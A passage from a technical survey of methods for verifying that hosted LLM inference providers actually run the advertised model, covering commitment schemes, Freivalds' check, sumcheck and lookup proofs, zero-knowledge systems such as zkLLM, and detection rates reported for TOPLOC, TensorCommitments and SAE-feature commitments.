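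Anchuri and colleagues count all these attempts as failures because the forged activations stayed far from the true ones, but a forged trace can pass without resembling the true trace. In both attacks on Llama-2-7B, the attacker changes the numbers at the start and runs the model forward from them. The later activations follow correctly from the earlier ones, so they pass the path test however far they are from the true values. The only contradiction is between the invented numbers and the client's prompt. Checking a path would probably expose it, because most of the invented numbers are wrong, but the separation values from later layers don't show this. The experiments also leave out the attack behind the $1/N$ limit, in which the provider puts the whole error into one neuron.

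### Two servers that disagree

Anchuri and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by sending the same query to two servers and assuming at least one is honest. If the answers differ, a referee identifies the correct one without running the model.

Both servers list all activations in the same order, with each neuron after the neurons that feed into it. Each server pairs every activation with a hash of all the activations before it and commits to the resulting list. If the two lists agree at some position, they must also agree everywhere before it, unless someone has found a hash collision. The referee can therefore use binary search to find the first activation on which they differ. It asks both servers to open the middle position, then continues in the second half if they agree and in the first half if they don't. The servers agree on all the inputs to the neuron it finds, so the referee recomputes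 that neuron's activation and accepts the server whose value is right.

The Llama-2-7B trace above has about 50 million entries, so the search would take 26 rounds. Unlike the path test, it finds even a single altered neuron. But it requires both servers to produce identical bits. If they use different GPUs, the first disagreement will probably be a harmless rounding difference, and the search will stop there instead of at the fraud. To avoid this, the servers would need to add numbers in a fixed order or run an integer version of the model.

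### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Recomputing single entries leaves most of a matrix unchecked. Freivalds' check, which the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, tests every entry of a matrix product at once. To verify that $AB = C$, the verifier picks a random vector $r$ and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

This takes three products of a matrix and a vector, which are much cheaper than a product of two matrices. For example, let

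$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}, \quad r = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then $Br$ is $(17, 23)$ and $A(Br)$ is $(63, 143)$. Since $Cr$ is also $(63, 143)$, the verifier accepts. If the provider claims 51 instead of 50 in the bottom right corner, $Cr$ becomes $(63, 145)$ and the verifier rejects.

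This false entry changes the result by the second number in $r$, so the check misses it only if that number is zero. When the entries of $r$ come from a field with $p$ elements, any false $C$ passes with probability at most $1/p$, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma for degree 1.

The check takes fewer multiplications than the full computation only with larger matrices. Applying a weight matrix with 5,120 rows and columns to 512 tokens takes 13.4 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 31 million.

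The provider must commit to $C$ before it learns $r$, or it could choose an error that $r$ does not reveal.

Alternatively, the verifier can choose $r$ in advance and keep it secret. It multiplies $r$ by each weight matrix $W$ once and stores the resulting vector $rW$ instead of the matrix. When the provider later opens an input $x$ and the output $z = Wx$, the verifier compares two single numbers:

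$$r \cdot z = (rW) \cdot x$$

For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, this takes about 10,000 multiplications instead of 26 million. But if the provider finds out $r$, it can construct false outputs that pass the check.

The check needs exact arithmetic, so it does not suit floating-point products. It also applies only to matrix products, so the verifier has to check softmax, normalization and other nonlinear steps separately.

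### CommitLLM

The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass developed CommitLLM, a commit-and-audit protocol for models with public weights. The provider keeps its usual GPU programs and records a trace while it answers, and the client audits the answer on an ordinary processor. Its developers tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, all with 8-bit integer weights and activations. Products of these integers are exact, so Freivalds' check can verify them without a tolerance.

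Recording the trace slowed the provider by 12% to 14%, far more than the 0.97% that Baser and colleagues report for theirs. A routine audit of the 70-billion-weight model took the client 1.3 ms per token. No ordinary processor can recompute all the matrix products in that time, since they take about 70 billion multiplications per token. Freivalds' check with stored vectors $rW$ would need only about 13 million, which is realistic. The Center does not name the check that took 1.3 ms in its announcement, so it is also possible that a routine audit covers only part of each token's computation.

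### Rerunning the whole answer

A verifier with a large enough GPU can recompute everything. In VeriLLM, a network of independent machines described by Wang and colleagues, other machines rerun the model and compare their hidden states with the provider's. Wang and colleagues estimate that this takes about 1% of the computation used for the original inference.

The verifier works faster than the provider because it already has the answer. The provider had to generate the answer one token at a time, but the verifier can append it to the prompt and process all the tokens in a single pass.

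Wang and colleagues calculate the 1% by dividing the number of prompt tokens by the total number of tokens, which is wrong because the verifier also processes the answer and performs about as many multiplications as the provider did. The verifier saves time because it reads the weights from memory once for all the tokens, while the provider has to read them again for each token it generates. When LLaMA2-13B generates a single answer on an A100, the GPU reads 26 GB of weights per token, which takes about 13 ms, or 6.7 seconds for 512 tokens.

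Measurements by Baser and colleagues still support a figure near 1%. In their test, TOPLOC's verifier, which also reruns the model, took 81 ms to check an answer that took 10.165 seconds to generate, or 0.8% of the generation time. The verifier used 71 GB of GPU memory. The percentage is higher for a busy provider because it generates many answers at once and reads the weights only once for all of them. The total amount of checking also grows with the number of machines that check each answer.

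Verifiers may skip the work and approve every answer, since most answers are honest. VeriLLM therefore requires them to submit randomly selected numbers from the hidden states they computed, and a program on a blockchain compares these numbers. The verifiers first commit to their results so that they can't copy each other. The system still depends on an honest majority among all verifiers in the network.

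### A client that stores 179 MB

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) addresses both the storage and the privacy problem. The client stores 179 MB for Llama 2-70B instead of the 140 GB of weights. It splits the work between two servers so that neither learns anything about the query, and checks the result using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights.

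Gupta and colleagues' protocol assumes that the two servers do not cooperate, though both may cheat. The two-server protocol of Anchuri and colleagues needs one honest server, and both servers see the query. Gupta and colleagues report that each server in their protocol does no more work than for an ordinary inference, so a client that pays both would spend roughly twice the usual price. They also report that their protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, an earlier system for private inference that does not let the client verify the answer.

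## Checking a challenged step with a proof of its arithmetic

To recompute a challenged layer, the verifier needs the layer's weights and some of its hidden states. If the provider wants to keep these secret, or the client can't store them, the provider can supply a cryptographic proof that the layer's committed output follows from its committed input and the committed weights. The verifier checks the proof against those three commitments without needing the weights or hidden states themselves. The proof also covers every entry of the layer, whereas recomputation usually covers only a few. But generating it takes the provider far more computation. When Xia and colleagues proved a single layer of a 7-billion-weight model, the proof took 249 to 341 times as long as running the layer.

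### Reducing a matrix product to three openings

Most of a layer's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Freivalds' check tests a product with one random vector, but it still requires multiplying that vector by the matrices. With the sumcheck protocol, the verifier needs only one value from each of three committed polynomials.

Take the matrices from the example of Freivalds' check, $A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$, $B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$ and $C = AB = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$, and number the rows and columns 0 and 1. These polynomials take the values of the entries at those points:

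$$A(x,k) = 1 + 2x + k, \quad B(k,y) = 5 + 2k + y, \quad C(x,y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy$$

For instance, $C(1,1) = 50$. Because $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$, the following equation holds for all $x$ and $y$, not only for 0 and 1:

$$C(x,y) = A(x,0)\,B(0,y) + A(x,1)\,B(1,y)$$

The provider commits to the three polynomials, and the check then runs modulo 101:

1. The verifier picks a random point, say $x = 2$ and $y = 3$. The provider opens $C$ there as 100.
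2. The provider sends the polynomial $g(k) = A(2,k)\,B(k,3) = 2k^2 + 18k + 40$. The verifier confirms that $g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100$.
3. The verifier picks a random $k$, say 4. The provider opens $A(2,4) = 9$ and $B(4,3) = 16$. Their product is 144, which equals $g(4)$.

Suppose the provider had committed to 51 instead of 50 in the corner of $C$. The first opening would then give 106, or 5 modulo 101, and the provider would need a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. The values of the true $g$ add up to 100, so the provider would have to send a false polynomial. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so a random $k$ exposes the false one with probability at least 99/101. In a field with $2^{254}$ elements, the provider has practically no chance of passing the check.

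In LLaMA2-13B, each entry of such a product is a sum of 5,120 terms instead of two. The protocol writes $k$ as 13 binary digits and handles one digit per round, which halves the number of terms in the sum. After 13 rounds, only three openings remain.

The provider's work in these rounds grows with the size of the matrices rather than the number of multiplications, so sumcheck itself takes fairly little computation. Xia and colleagues attribute the high overhead of proofs partly to two other tasks. The provider has to recompute the model with field elements, which are often 256 bits wide, while GPUs are built for 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. It must also commit to the intermediate values, which can take up much more space than the model.

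### Lookup tables for nonlinear functions

Sumcheck handles sums and products, but a layer also contains exponentials, square roots and activation functions. The provider handles these with a public table of all valid input–output pairs, proving that every pair in its computation appears in the table.

Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, turn this into an equation between fractions. Suppose the provider encodes each pair as a single number, the table contains 2, 3 and 5, and the layer uses 3, 5 and 3 again. Then

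$$\frac{1}{X+3} + \frac{1}{X+5} + \frac{1}{X+3} = \frac{0}{X+2} + \frac{2}{X+3} + \frac{1}{X+5}$$

The numerators on the right are the number of times the layer used each pair. If the layer had used a pair outside the table, say 6, the left side would contain $1/(X+6)$, and no choice of counts could make the two sides equal. The verifier tests the equation at one random $X$, and the prover uses sumcheck to prove the two sums.

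Softmax is harder because each output depends on a whole row of scores, and no table can list every possible row. Sun and colleagues use the fact that subtracting the same constant from every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged. The provider chooses the constant that makes the exponentials add up to 1, so each output is the exponential of one shifted score. To keep the tables small, it splits the shifted score into digits and looks up each digit separately. In base 16, for example, 35 is $3 + 2 \times 16$, and $e^{-35} = e^{-3} \times e^{-32}$. The verifier checks that each row of outputs adds up to 1, allowing for rounding, but not how the provider found the constant.

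With these methods, zkLLM proved a complete pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on an A100. The proof was smaller than 200 kB and took one to three seconds to verify. Xia and colleagues later ran a reworked public version of the code on one layer of a 7-billion-weight model and estimated that all 32 layers would take 25.5 minutes. That is almost twice the time zkLLM reported for the larger model, although they used a different type of A100.

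### The cost of proving a few pieces

Lim and Yong reduce the work by proving only some pieces of the run. To measure the reduction, they recorded one run of TinyLlama with the prompt "The sky is" and room for eight tokens. They divided it into 47 pieces and proved different numbers of them, always including the first and last, which tie the run to the client's prompt and answer.

| Pieces proved | Committing and proving | Verification | Proof size |
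|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first and last) | 62.5 s | 0.9 s | 75.5 KiB |
| 4 | 159.1 s | 1.5 s | 1.25 MiB |
| 7 | 276.8 s | 1.7 s | 1.77 MiB |
| 12 | 324.7 s | 3.7 s | 5.08 MiB |
| All 47 | 1,256.1 s | 17.7 s | 25.98 MiB |

Proving seven pieces takes 22% of the time for all 47 and produces 6.8% of the data. Time and data do not rise in proportion to the number of pieces because the pieces differ in size and each row of the table comes from a single random selection. The times exclude 88 seconds for running the integer model and 353 seconds for committing to the weights, which the provider has to do only once per model.

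Lim and Yong also completed one run of Llama-2-70B, again with room for only eight tokens, on a server with 2 TB of memory and no GPU.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Preparing the integer weights (once per model) | 8,906 s |
| Committing to the weights (once per model) | 10,553 s |
| Running the integer model | 48,706 s |
| Committing to all 163 pieces and proving five | 1,259 s |
| Verifying the 4.34 MiB proof | 46.3 s |

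The run took 13.5 hours, compared with 21 minutes for the proof, because the integer model ran on a single processor thread. At 32 bytes per field element, the weights would take up 2.24 TB of memory, so the program converted and committed to them in batches and needed only about 60 GB for this step. Lim and Yong did not try to prove all 163 pieces.

The verifier needed none of the 70 billion weights, but it does need a description of the model and the commitments to its weights. These took up 118 KiB for TinyLlama in another experiment. Verification still takes longer for larger models, because the verifier has to work out the layout of the whole run before it can check the selected pieces.

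### Twelve requests in one proof

For short texts, the proving time depends mainly on the weights. When Lim and Yong doubled TinyLlama's context from 8 to 16 tokens, the proving time rose only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. They therefore join several requests into one long text and prove them together, with a mask in the attention blocks that keeps each request's tokens from using information from the others. In a test with three requests, replacing the text of two did not change the answer to the third.

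| Requests | One shared proof | Separate proofs | Shared proof, per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0 s | 99.0 s | 99.0 s |
| 3 | 116.4 s | 295.6 s | 38.8 s |
| 6 | 144.3 s | 594 s (estimate) | 24.1 s |
| 12 | 181.9 s | 1,188 s (estimate) | 15.2 s |

Proving twelve requests separately therefore takes about 6.5 times as long as proving them together. But when they are proved together, all twelve share one random selection of pieces, so the client gets less protection than from twelve separate audits. Combining requests can also change an answer, because the model's position encoding and rounding depend on where a request sits in the combined text.

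These requests had at most 16 tokens each, and the savings would probably be smaller for realistic prompts. On GPT-2, the proof of an attention piece took 3.35 seconds for 16 tokens and 10.05 seconds for 256. When Xia and colleagues proved fine-tuning steps on a 7-billion-weight model, opening the commitments to the weights took about 11.5 seconds for any length between 64 and 2,048 tokens, while the time to open those to the intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. Once the work on the intermediate values takes up most of the time, sharing the work on the weights saves little of the total.

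### NanoZK: small proofs in a chain

In Wang's NanoZK, the provider proves each layer separately and hides both the weights and the hidden states from the verifier. It publishes a commitment $B_\ell$ to the state after each layer $\ell$. Each commitment is a single point on an elliptic curve and includes a random number, so it reveals nothing about the state. The proof for layer $\ell$ refers to $B_{\ell-1}$ and $B_\ell$, and the next proof refers to $B_\ell$ and $B_{\ell+1}$, so both proofs have to use the same state after layer $\ell$.

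A chain of hashes fixes the order of the commitments:

$$c_\ell = H(c_{\ell-1} ‖ B_\ell ‖ \ell)$$

The verifier computes these hashes itself, because proving a SHA-256 hash inside a layer proof would add about 25,000 constraints (equations that the provider has to prove). Each layer proof also shows that the weights belong to a published hash tree of the whole model. The scheme needs no trusted set-up.

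Wang describes the proofs as constant in size, at 3.2 to 3.7 KB for an attention or feed-forward block of any width. The detailed attention results in the same paper list larger proofs that grow slowly with the width (the number of values per token in the residual stream):

| Width | Attention proof: size | Attention: proving | Attention: verification | Whole layer: proving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
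| 16 | 5.2 KB | 0.9 s | 0.013 s | 6.1 s |
| 64 | 5.5 KB | 22.0 s | 0.365 s | 39.5 s |
| 128 | 5.7 KB | 92.9 s | 1.7 s | 94.2 s |
| 256 | 5.8 KB | 184.3 s | 3.4 s | not measured |
| 768 (projected, GPU) | 6.9 KB | 25 s | not given | 68 s |

Growth this slow would hardly matter for a client, but there is little evidence for wide models. At width 256, proving a whole layer needed more than the 64 GB of memory available. The last row, at the width of the smallest GPT-2, is extrapolated from CPU measurements, assuming a GPU would be 15 to 30 times faster. LLaMA2-13B is 20 times as wide as the widest attention block Wang measured.

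Small proofs can also be slow to verify. Wang projects that checking all 12 layers of GPT-2 would take about six minutes on one processor core, or 30 seconds with 12 threads.

NanoZK proves matrix products by writing out each multiplication as a constraint instead of using sumcheck, which probably explains much of its proving time. At 68 seconds per layer, proving GPT-2's 12 layers would take about 14 minutes. Wang's own comparison lists 15.8 seconds for zkLLM on the same model, though with a 126 KB proof, compared with 83 KB for NanoZK. Wang names sumcheck as a natural next step.

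The constant time reported for feed-forward blocks, about 6.3 seconds at every width from 64 to 768, is also hard to explain. Wang attributes it to a fixed circuit (the table of constraints) that has $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ rows. But at width 768, a feed-forward block takes 4.7 million multiplications for a single token, so each row would have to hold 36 of them, and more if the proof covers several tokens.

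### ZK-DeepSeek: one proof for a whole model

A chain of layer proofs grows with the number of layers. Recursive proofs avoid this growth because one proof can show that two earlier proofs are valid and so replace them both. Repeating this step merges any number of proofs into one of fixed size.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025, a different author from NanoZK's) applies this method to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Its system, ZK-DeepSeek, splits each matrix into segments, proves them separately and merges the proofs in pairs. Every proof, merged or not, is 32 to 36 KB, and a merged proof for a whole component takes about a third of a second to verify.

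The paper gives times for eight components of the model, all for 24 tokens on a desktop computer without GPU acceleration. One softmax took 39,456 seconds, or 11 hours. One matrix product, with a 7,168 by 512 weight matrix, took 204,138 seconds, or more than two days. About 95% of that time went into work that depends only on the weights, and the provider can reuse the result for later requests. A second request would still take about two and a half hours for this one product.

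The matrix contains 3.7 million of the model's 671 billion weights. At the same speed, preparing the proofs for all the weights would take about 1,100 years. The author expects a GPU version to be several orders of magnitude faster, but even a thousandfold speedup would leave more than a year of preparation. The measurements support the claim that each component's proof has constant size, but they do not include a proof of the whole model.

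### FlashProve-Next: proofs of the floating-point run

All these systems prove an integer or fixed-point version of the model. Song objects that providers don't normally run this version. If a provider answers with its usual floating-point model, the integer version may give a different result, and then an honest provider cannot produce a proof.

The failure depends on the hidden states, so it can also reveal information about them. Song calculates that even if only one honest response in a million fails, an attacker who sends about a million requests can learn something about those states. Lim and Yong avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model itself.

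In Song's FlashProve-Next, the provider runs its normal software and records the floating-point states. A later proof recomputes selected operations from their committed inputs and shows that the recorded outputs lie within an error limit. The limit comes from published rounding rules for each operation. The proof hides the weights, the hidden states and any secret system prompt.

Honest runs pass only if the software follows those rules. In tests on two small models with 32-bit sums, none of 392,928 operations exceeded its limit. PyTorch's default settings allow some sums in 16 bits. With those settings, 2,268 of 3,024 results from two kinds of matrix product in Qwen3-0.6B exceeded their limits, by a factor of up to 31.

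The guarantee covers only large deviations. By default, it allows a provider to compute just under half of the work incorrectly, measured by cost, or replace just under half of the generated tokens. In return, the provider can safely derive the sample from its own commitment, which would be unsafe with Lim and Yong's three samples. Song divides the checks into three groups: work on the prompt, work on the generated tokens, and the choice of each token. The proof samples 105 items from each. If at least half of a group is wrong, all its samples miss the errors with a probability of at most $2^{-105}$, so even $2^{64}$ attempts give the provider a chance of only

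$$2^{64} \times 2^{-105} = 2^{-41}$$

Lowering the threshold from one half to one tenth would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times the proving work.

For Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, one proof took 450.2 seconds on a GPU and was 8 MiB. The proof used a setting with fewer samples that relies on outside randomness. Song has not yet proved that this faster version of the prover hides the secret values. The provider must also publish a one-time proof about the committed weights, which took 3,624 seconds.

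### Speeds in late 2026

Proving is now faster than it was with zkLLM, but the fastest systems with public code handle only small models. DeepProve, whose code Lim and Yong build on, proves whole generated answers. According to the survey by Xia and colleagues, DeepProve's developers reached 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a 270-million-weight version of Gemma 3. When Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve on the Gemma model with a 1,024-token prompt, producing the proof took 1,278 seconds and 260 GB of main memory, and the proof was 18 MB. They could not get DeepProve to work with a 7-billion-weight model in any configuration.

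The company Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 on one H100 GPU, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. That is about 20 times zkLLM's speed, with a model more than twice as large. However, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Attestable had not said which proof system it uses, so outsiders could not review its security. As of 12 August 2026, the company had also published nothing that would let others repeat the benchmarks.

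### Proof or recomputation

The choice between a proof and recomputation depends mostly on who may see the weights and how much time the provider can spend.

| | Recomputing entries (Baser and colleagues) | Proof without masking (Lim and Yong) | Zero-knowledge proof (zkLLM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier holds the weights | Yes, 26 GB for LLaMA2-13B | No | No |
| What the verifier learns | Inputs of every checked entry | Possibly something about weights and states | Only that the statement is true |
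| Checked part of a selected layer | A few entries | All entries | All entries |
| Provider's reported extra time | 0.1 s (13 billion weights) | 1,259 s for five pieces (70 billion weights) | 803 s for all layers (13 billion weights) |

The middle column needs masking because each opening in a sumcheck proof is a weighted sum of secret numbers. One sum reveals little about a large matrix, but a client can collect many over time. Zero-knowledge systems hide these sums by adding random values, and Sun and colleagues describe the extra work as negligible.

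For a model with public weights, recomputation therefore takes much less computation than a proof, as long as the client can store the weights and checking a few entries per layer is enough. With secret weights, the client needs a proof and has less assurance about the model. Xia and colleagues warn that a provider can keep the advertised architecture and number of weights but choose values that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. Every layer proof would still be valid. Public weights limit this trick because outsiders can inspect and test them.

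The software must also prove the intended statement. The reworked zkLLM code that Xia and colleagues tested did not tie the values of the weights to the proof, so they could change only the weights and the verifier would still accept.

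## What tests against cheating providers have found

Xia and colleagues found the flaw in the zkLLM code by acting as a dishonest provider. Other researchers have tested checks that need less computation in the same way, counting how often the verifier rejects a dishonest run. Detection rates in these tests range from 1.3% to 100%, but they are hard to compare because the tests include very different cheats and treat honest runs differently.

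### Reading a detection rate

A detection rate means little without the share of honest runs that the verifier also rejects, because a verifier that rejects every run detects 100% of cheating. Tightening the tolerance raises both rates. When cheating is rare, even a low rate of false rejections can produce more false alarms than true ones. For example, if a provider cheats on 100 of 100,000 requests, a verifier that catches 96% of the cheating and rejects 1% of the honest runs raises 96 true alarms and 999 false ones.

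An overall detection rate also depends on the mix of cheats tested. If a verifier catches 99% of one cheat and 60% of another, its overall rate is 79.5% when the test has equal numbers of each, and 95.1% when nine out of ten are the kind it catches more often. A real provider would pick whichever cheat works best, and if it knows the checking rule, it can search for that cheat in private.

The number of trials limits how precise the rate can be. If none of $n$ independent trials fails, the true failure rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

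$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is about 3% for 100 trials without a failure and 0.15% for 2,000. Repeated runs of the same prompt or cheat are not fully independent, so they add less certainty than the same number of independent runs would.

### TOPLOC's fingerprint of the last layer

TOPLOC, a method from Prime Intellect, is the main baseline for later systems. Once every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest numbers in the last layer's output, because rounding disturbs large numbers less than small ones. *TOPLOC* supports this choice with 2,000 runs of Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries. The provider's and verifier's exponents agreed for 99.5% of the 128 largest entries, but for only 91.5% of all entries.

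Storing each number with its position would take six bytes, or 768 bytes for all 128. TOPLOC instead stores a polynomial that passes through the 128 values, which has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. The provider gets the points for this polynomial by dividing every position by the same number and keeping the remainders, which must all be different. For positions 5, 12 and 20, dividing by 7 or 8 gives two equal remainders, but dividing by 9 gives 5, 3 and 2. The divisor takes two more bytes, for a total of 258. The provider sends all 258 bytes, which are only a compressed copy of the data, unlike a KZG commitment.

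To check the copy, the verifier must rerun the whole model to get its own last-layer numbers. It then finds the 128 largest and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. It accepts the run if enough exponents match and, where they do, the mantissas differ only slightly.

Prime Intellect's original tests produced no errors:

| Test | Verifier's decision |
|---|---|
| Four models with 8 to 70 billion weights, each checked against all four, 2,000 prompts | Accepted every matching pair and rejected all others |
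| Three hidden system prompts, each on three models | Rejected all |
| BF16 run presented as FP32 | Rejected all |
| Honest runs on A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs, 400 prompts | Accepted all |
| Honest runs with three different attention programs | Accepted all |

The version of *TOPLOC* in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning also gives the accuracy as 100%.

Some of these cheats were easy to catch. When a provider claimed FP32 but ran the model in BF16, the average mantissa difference was at least 27,892, more than a hundred times the limit of 256. The margin between 8-bit and BF16 runs was much smaller. Based on preliminary tests, Prime Intellect thinks the method may distinguish them reliably only if the provider and the verifier use the same hardware and attention program. Karvonen and colleagues also found that TOPLOC misses small changes such as quantization.

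Prime Intellect chose the limits after looking at some of the error statistics it reports, so the absence of false rejections is partly a result of that choice. The mantissa limit does leave some margin, since the largest average difference in an honest BF16 run was 6.3 and the limit is 10. The exponent limit is ambiguous. The published procedure rejects a run if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ, but at least 100 matched in every honest run, so Prime Intellect probably meant to require at least 90 matches.

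Like any check of hidden states alone, TOPLOC cannot detect a provider that lets a small model write the answer and then runs the advertised model over it. A customer could also make an honest provider fail the check by searching for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors. *TOPLOC* mentions this attack but does not test it.

### TensorCommitments against TOPLOC

Baser and colleagues report that TensorCommitments detected 96.02% of attacks on LLaMA2-13B, compared with 82.59% for TOPLOC. On three newer models, TensorCommitments detected between 94.86% and 96.34% of attacks.

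The TensorCommitments paper compares its method with TOPLOC on 100 attacks, each run with ten random seeds. Some attacks used the hidden system prompts from TOPLOC's tests, and both methods caught nearly all of these. Others added noise to the model's weights, and TensorCommitments' median detection rate on these was 12% higher than TOPLOC's. The largest gap, 48%, was on attacks that changed the wording of the prompt or the answer.

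Baser and colleagues designed the noise and wording attacks to evade last-layer fingerprints. The attacks barely changed the largest values in the last layer, so TOPLOC had little to detect. This shows that a provider who knows about the fingerprint can evade it, but not how often TOPLOC would miss a provider that only wants to save money. Baser and colleagues did not design equally specific attacks against the tolerance in their own system.

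They also write that Prime Intellect tuned TOPLOC's limits to the hidden-prompt attacks, but *TOPLOC* reports that the limits came from comparing attention implementations and number formats. Prime Intellect set them using other models, so they may not suit LLaMA2.

The paper does not explain its result for changed wording, which needs explaining because checking the layers' arithmetic does not expose an altered prompt. TensorCommitments could catch the change by comparing the first committed state with the client's prompt, but the audit described in the paper only recomputes entries from earlier committed states, so it would not make this comparison. Alternatively, TensorCommitments could detect a last-layer value that the attacker had overwritten.

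Another figure in the same comparison looks wrong. Baser and colleagues list a 0% detection rate for a method that sends the complete last-layer activations, although they call it a high-accuracy upper bound. TOPLOC's fingerprint contains only part of this data, so a sensible check of all of it should catch at least as much cheating as TOPLOC does.

#### Cheats that save money

In a separate test, Baser and colleagues tried three cheats that reduce the provider's costs. One replaces weight matrices with low-rank approximations, which keep only a matrix's strongest directions. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, keeping 512 directions cuts the multiplications per token from 26.2 million to 5.2 million. Another cheat skips whole layers, and the third uses 4-bit arithmetic while claiming to use FP16, a 16-bit format.

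| Cheat | TOPLOC | TensorCommitments |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank weights | 73% | 92% |
| Skipped layers | 97% | 99% |
| 4-bit arithmetic presented as FP16 | 62% | 90% |

These results are more relevant to ordinary fraud, because Baser and colleagues did not design the cheats to preserve the last-layer fingerprint. They do not give the number of trials. If each rate came from 100 trials, the results for skipped layers would be three misses against one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gaps for low-rank weights and 4-bit arithmetic would be too large to explain by chance.

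The rates also depend on how many layers the provider changed and how many the verifier checked, and the paper gives neither number for this test. If a provider skips half of LLaMA2-13B's 40 layers, a verifier that checks six layers at random has a 99% chance of picking at least one skipped layer. If the provider skips only two layers, the verifier must check 36 to have the same chance, so little can be inferred from the reported rate about how often smaller cheats would be caught.

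Baser and colleagues do not report the false rejection rate or the tolerance they used, so a reader cannot tell how much of the advantage comes from checking earlier layers and how much from a stricter tolerance. They also did not test cheating with 8-bit weights, which is harder to detect.

### Committing to sparse features

In some methods, such as SVIP, the verifier requests evidence only after the customer has received the answer. SVIP's verifier asks the provider for a value computed from a hidden state. A dishonest provider can serve customers from a cheap model and run the advertised one only when such a request arrives. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) addresses this by attaching a commitment to every answer.

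The commitment covers features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The provider applies the autoencoder at one published layer and keeps the 32 strongest features for each token. It puts these features into a hash tree, together with hashes of the prompt and the answer, and publishes the root. Later, the verifier opens the features at a few random tokens.

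The provider now has to commit before it knows which answers the verifier will check. It can commit to the substitute model's features, which the verifier may recognise as wrong, or also run the advertised model for every answer. In Liu's test, running both models took 97% as long as honest service, so a provider would save little time.

That saving could be much larger with other software. As with TOPLOC, a provider could run the advertised model once over the small model's finished answer, which takes about 1% as long as generating an answer. The provider could even stop at the published layer, which is slightly less than halfway through the Gemma models Liu tested. Later layers don't affect the features, so checking the features can't detect changes to those layers.

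#### Scores and substitutes

The verifier compares the opened features with reference features for 96 known test prompts. It divides each difference by the normal variation between machines, averages the results into a score, and rejects the run if the score exceeds a limit. Liu tested cheap models from the advertised model's family and from other families, and also trained some to imitate the advertised model's hidden states. The verifier rejected all of them. The table shows the trained substitute with the lowest score for each advertised model. The rise in perplexity measures how much the training damaged the substitute.

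| Advertised model | Score limit | Substitute's score | Perplexity before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.509 | 4.19 | 21.2 and 32.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.09 | 105.9 | 18.4 and 8,032 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.09 | 43.7 | 18.5 and 560 |

The Qwen substitute came closest, at 2.78 times the limit, after 24 minutes of training that cost about 32 cents. A commercial provider could spend far more, and Liu's claims do not cover full retraining. Liu also tried training substitutes directly against the score, but two runs with the same settings ended at 7.40 and 57.38. Because this training was unstable, a more careful attacker could probably do better.

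In the comparison with SVIP, Liu's verifier caught all eleven cheats and the SVIP-style check caught none. The misses follow from the set-up, because the advertised model answered the check each time, so together they count as only one demonstration of the value of committing early.

Liu set the limit at the highest score from 112 honest measurements on Qwen3-1.7B, so none of them could exceed it. The true rate of false rejections could be as high as 2.6%, even if the measurements were independent.

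A larger problem is that the experiments may not show that an honest answer to a customer's own question would pass. Liu calculates that a provider that invents its features must score at least 44 on Qwen3-1.7B, because no list of 32 features can match all 96 references. But this minimum applies to any list of 32 features, including an honest one, so the honest scores below 1.51 must come from a different comparison, presumably between each test prompt and its own reference. If so, the experiments show only that the features identify a model on known prompts.

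### Auditing a small share of requests

In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an auditor assesses the whole service instead of a particular answer. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer.

With every answer, the provider commits to the scores it used to choose each token. If a request is audited, a full-precision copy of the model processes the same tokens, and the proof shows how far the copy's scores are from the committed ones. The proof also shows that each token follows from the committed scores, which TOPLOC does not check.

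Guo and colleagues convert the scores to probabilities and measure the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 in one model and 0.6 and 0.4 in the other, the distance is 0.1. Honest runs rarely exceed this value:

| Model | Honest BF16 | 8-bit floating point | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.017% of tokens | 1.7% | 11% |
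| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | not tested |

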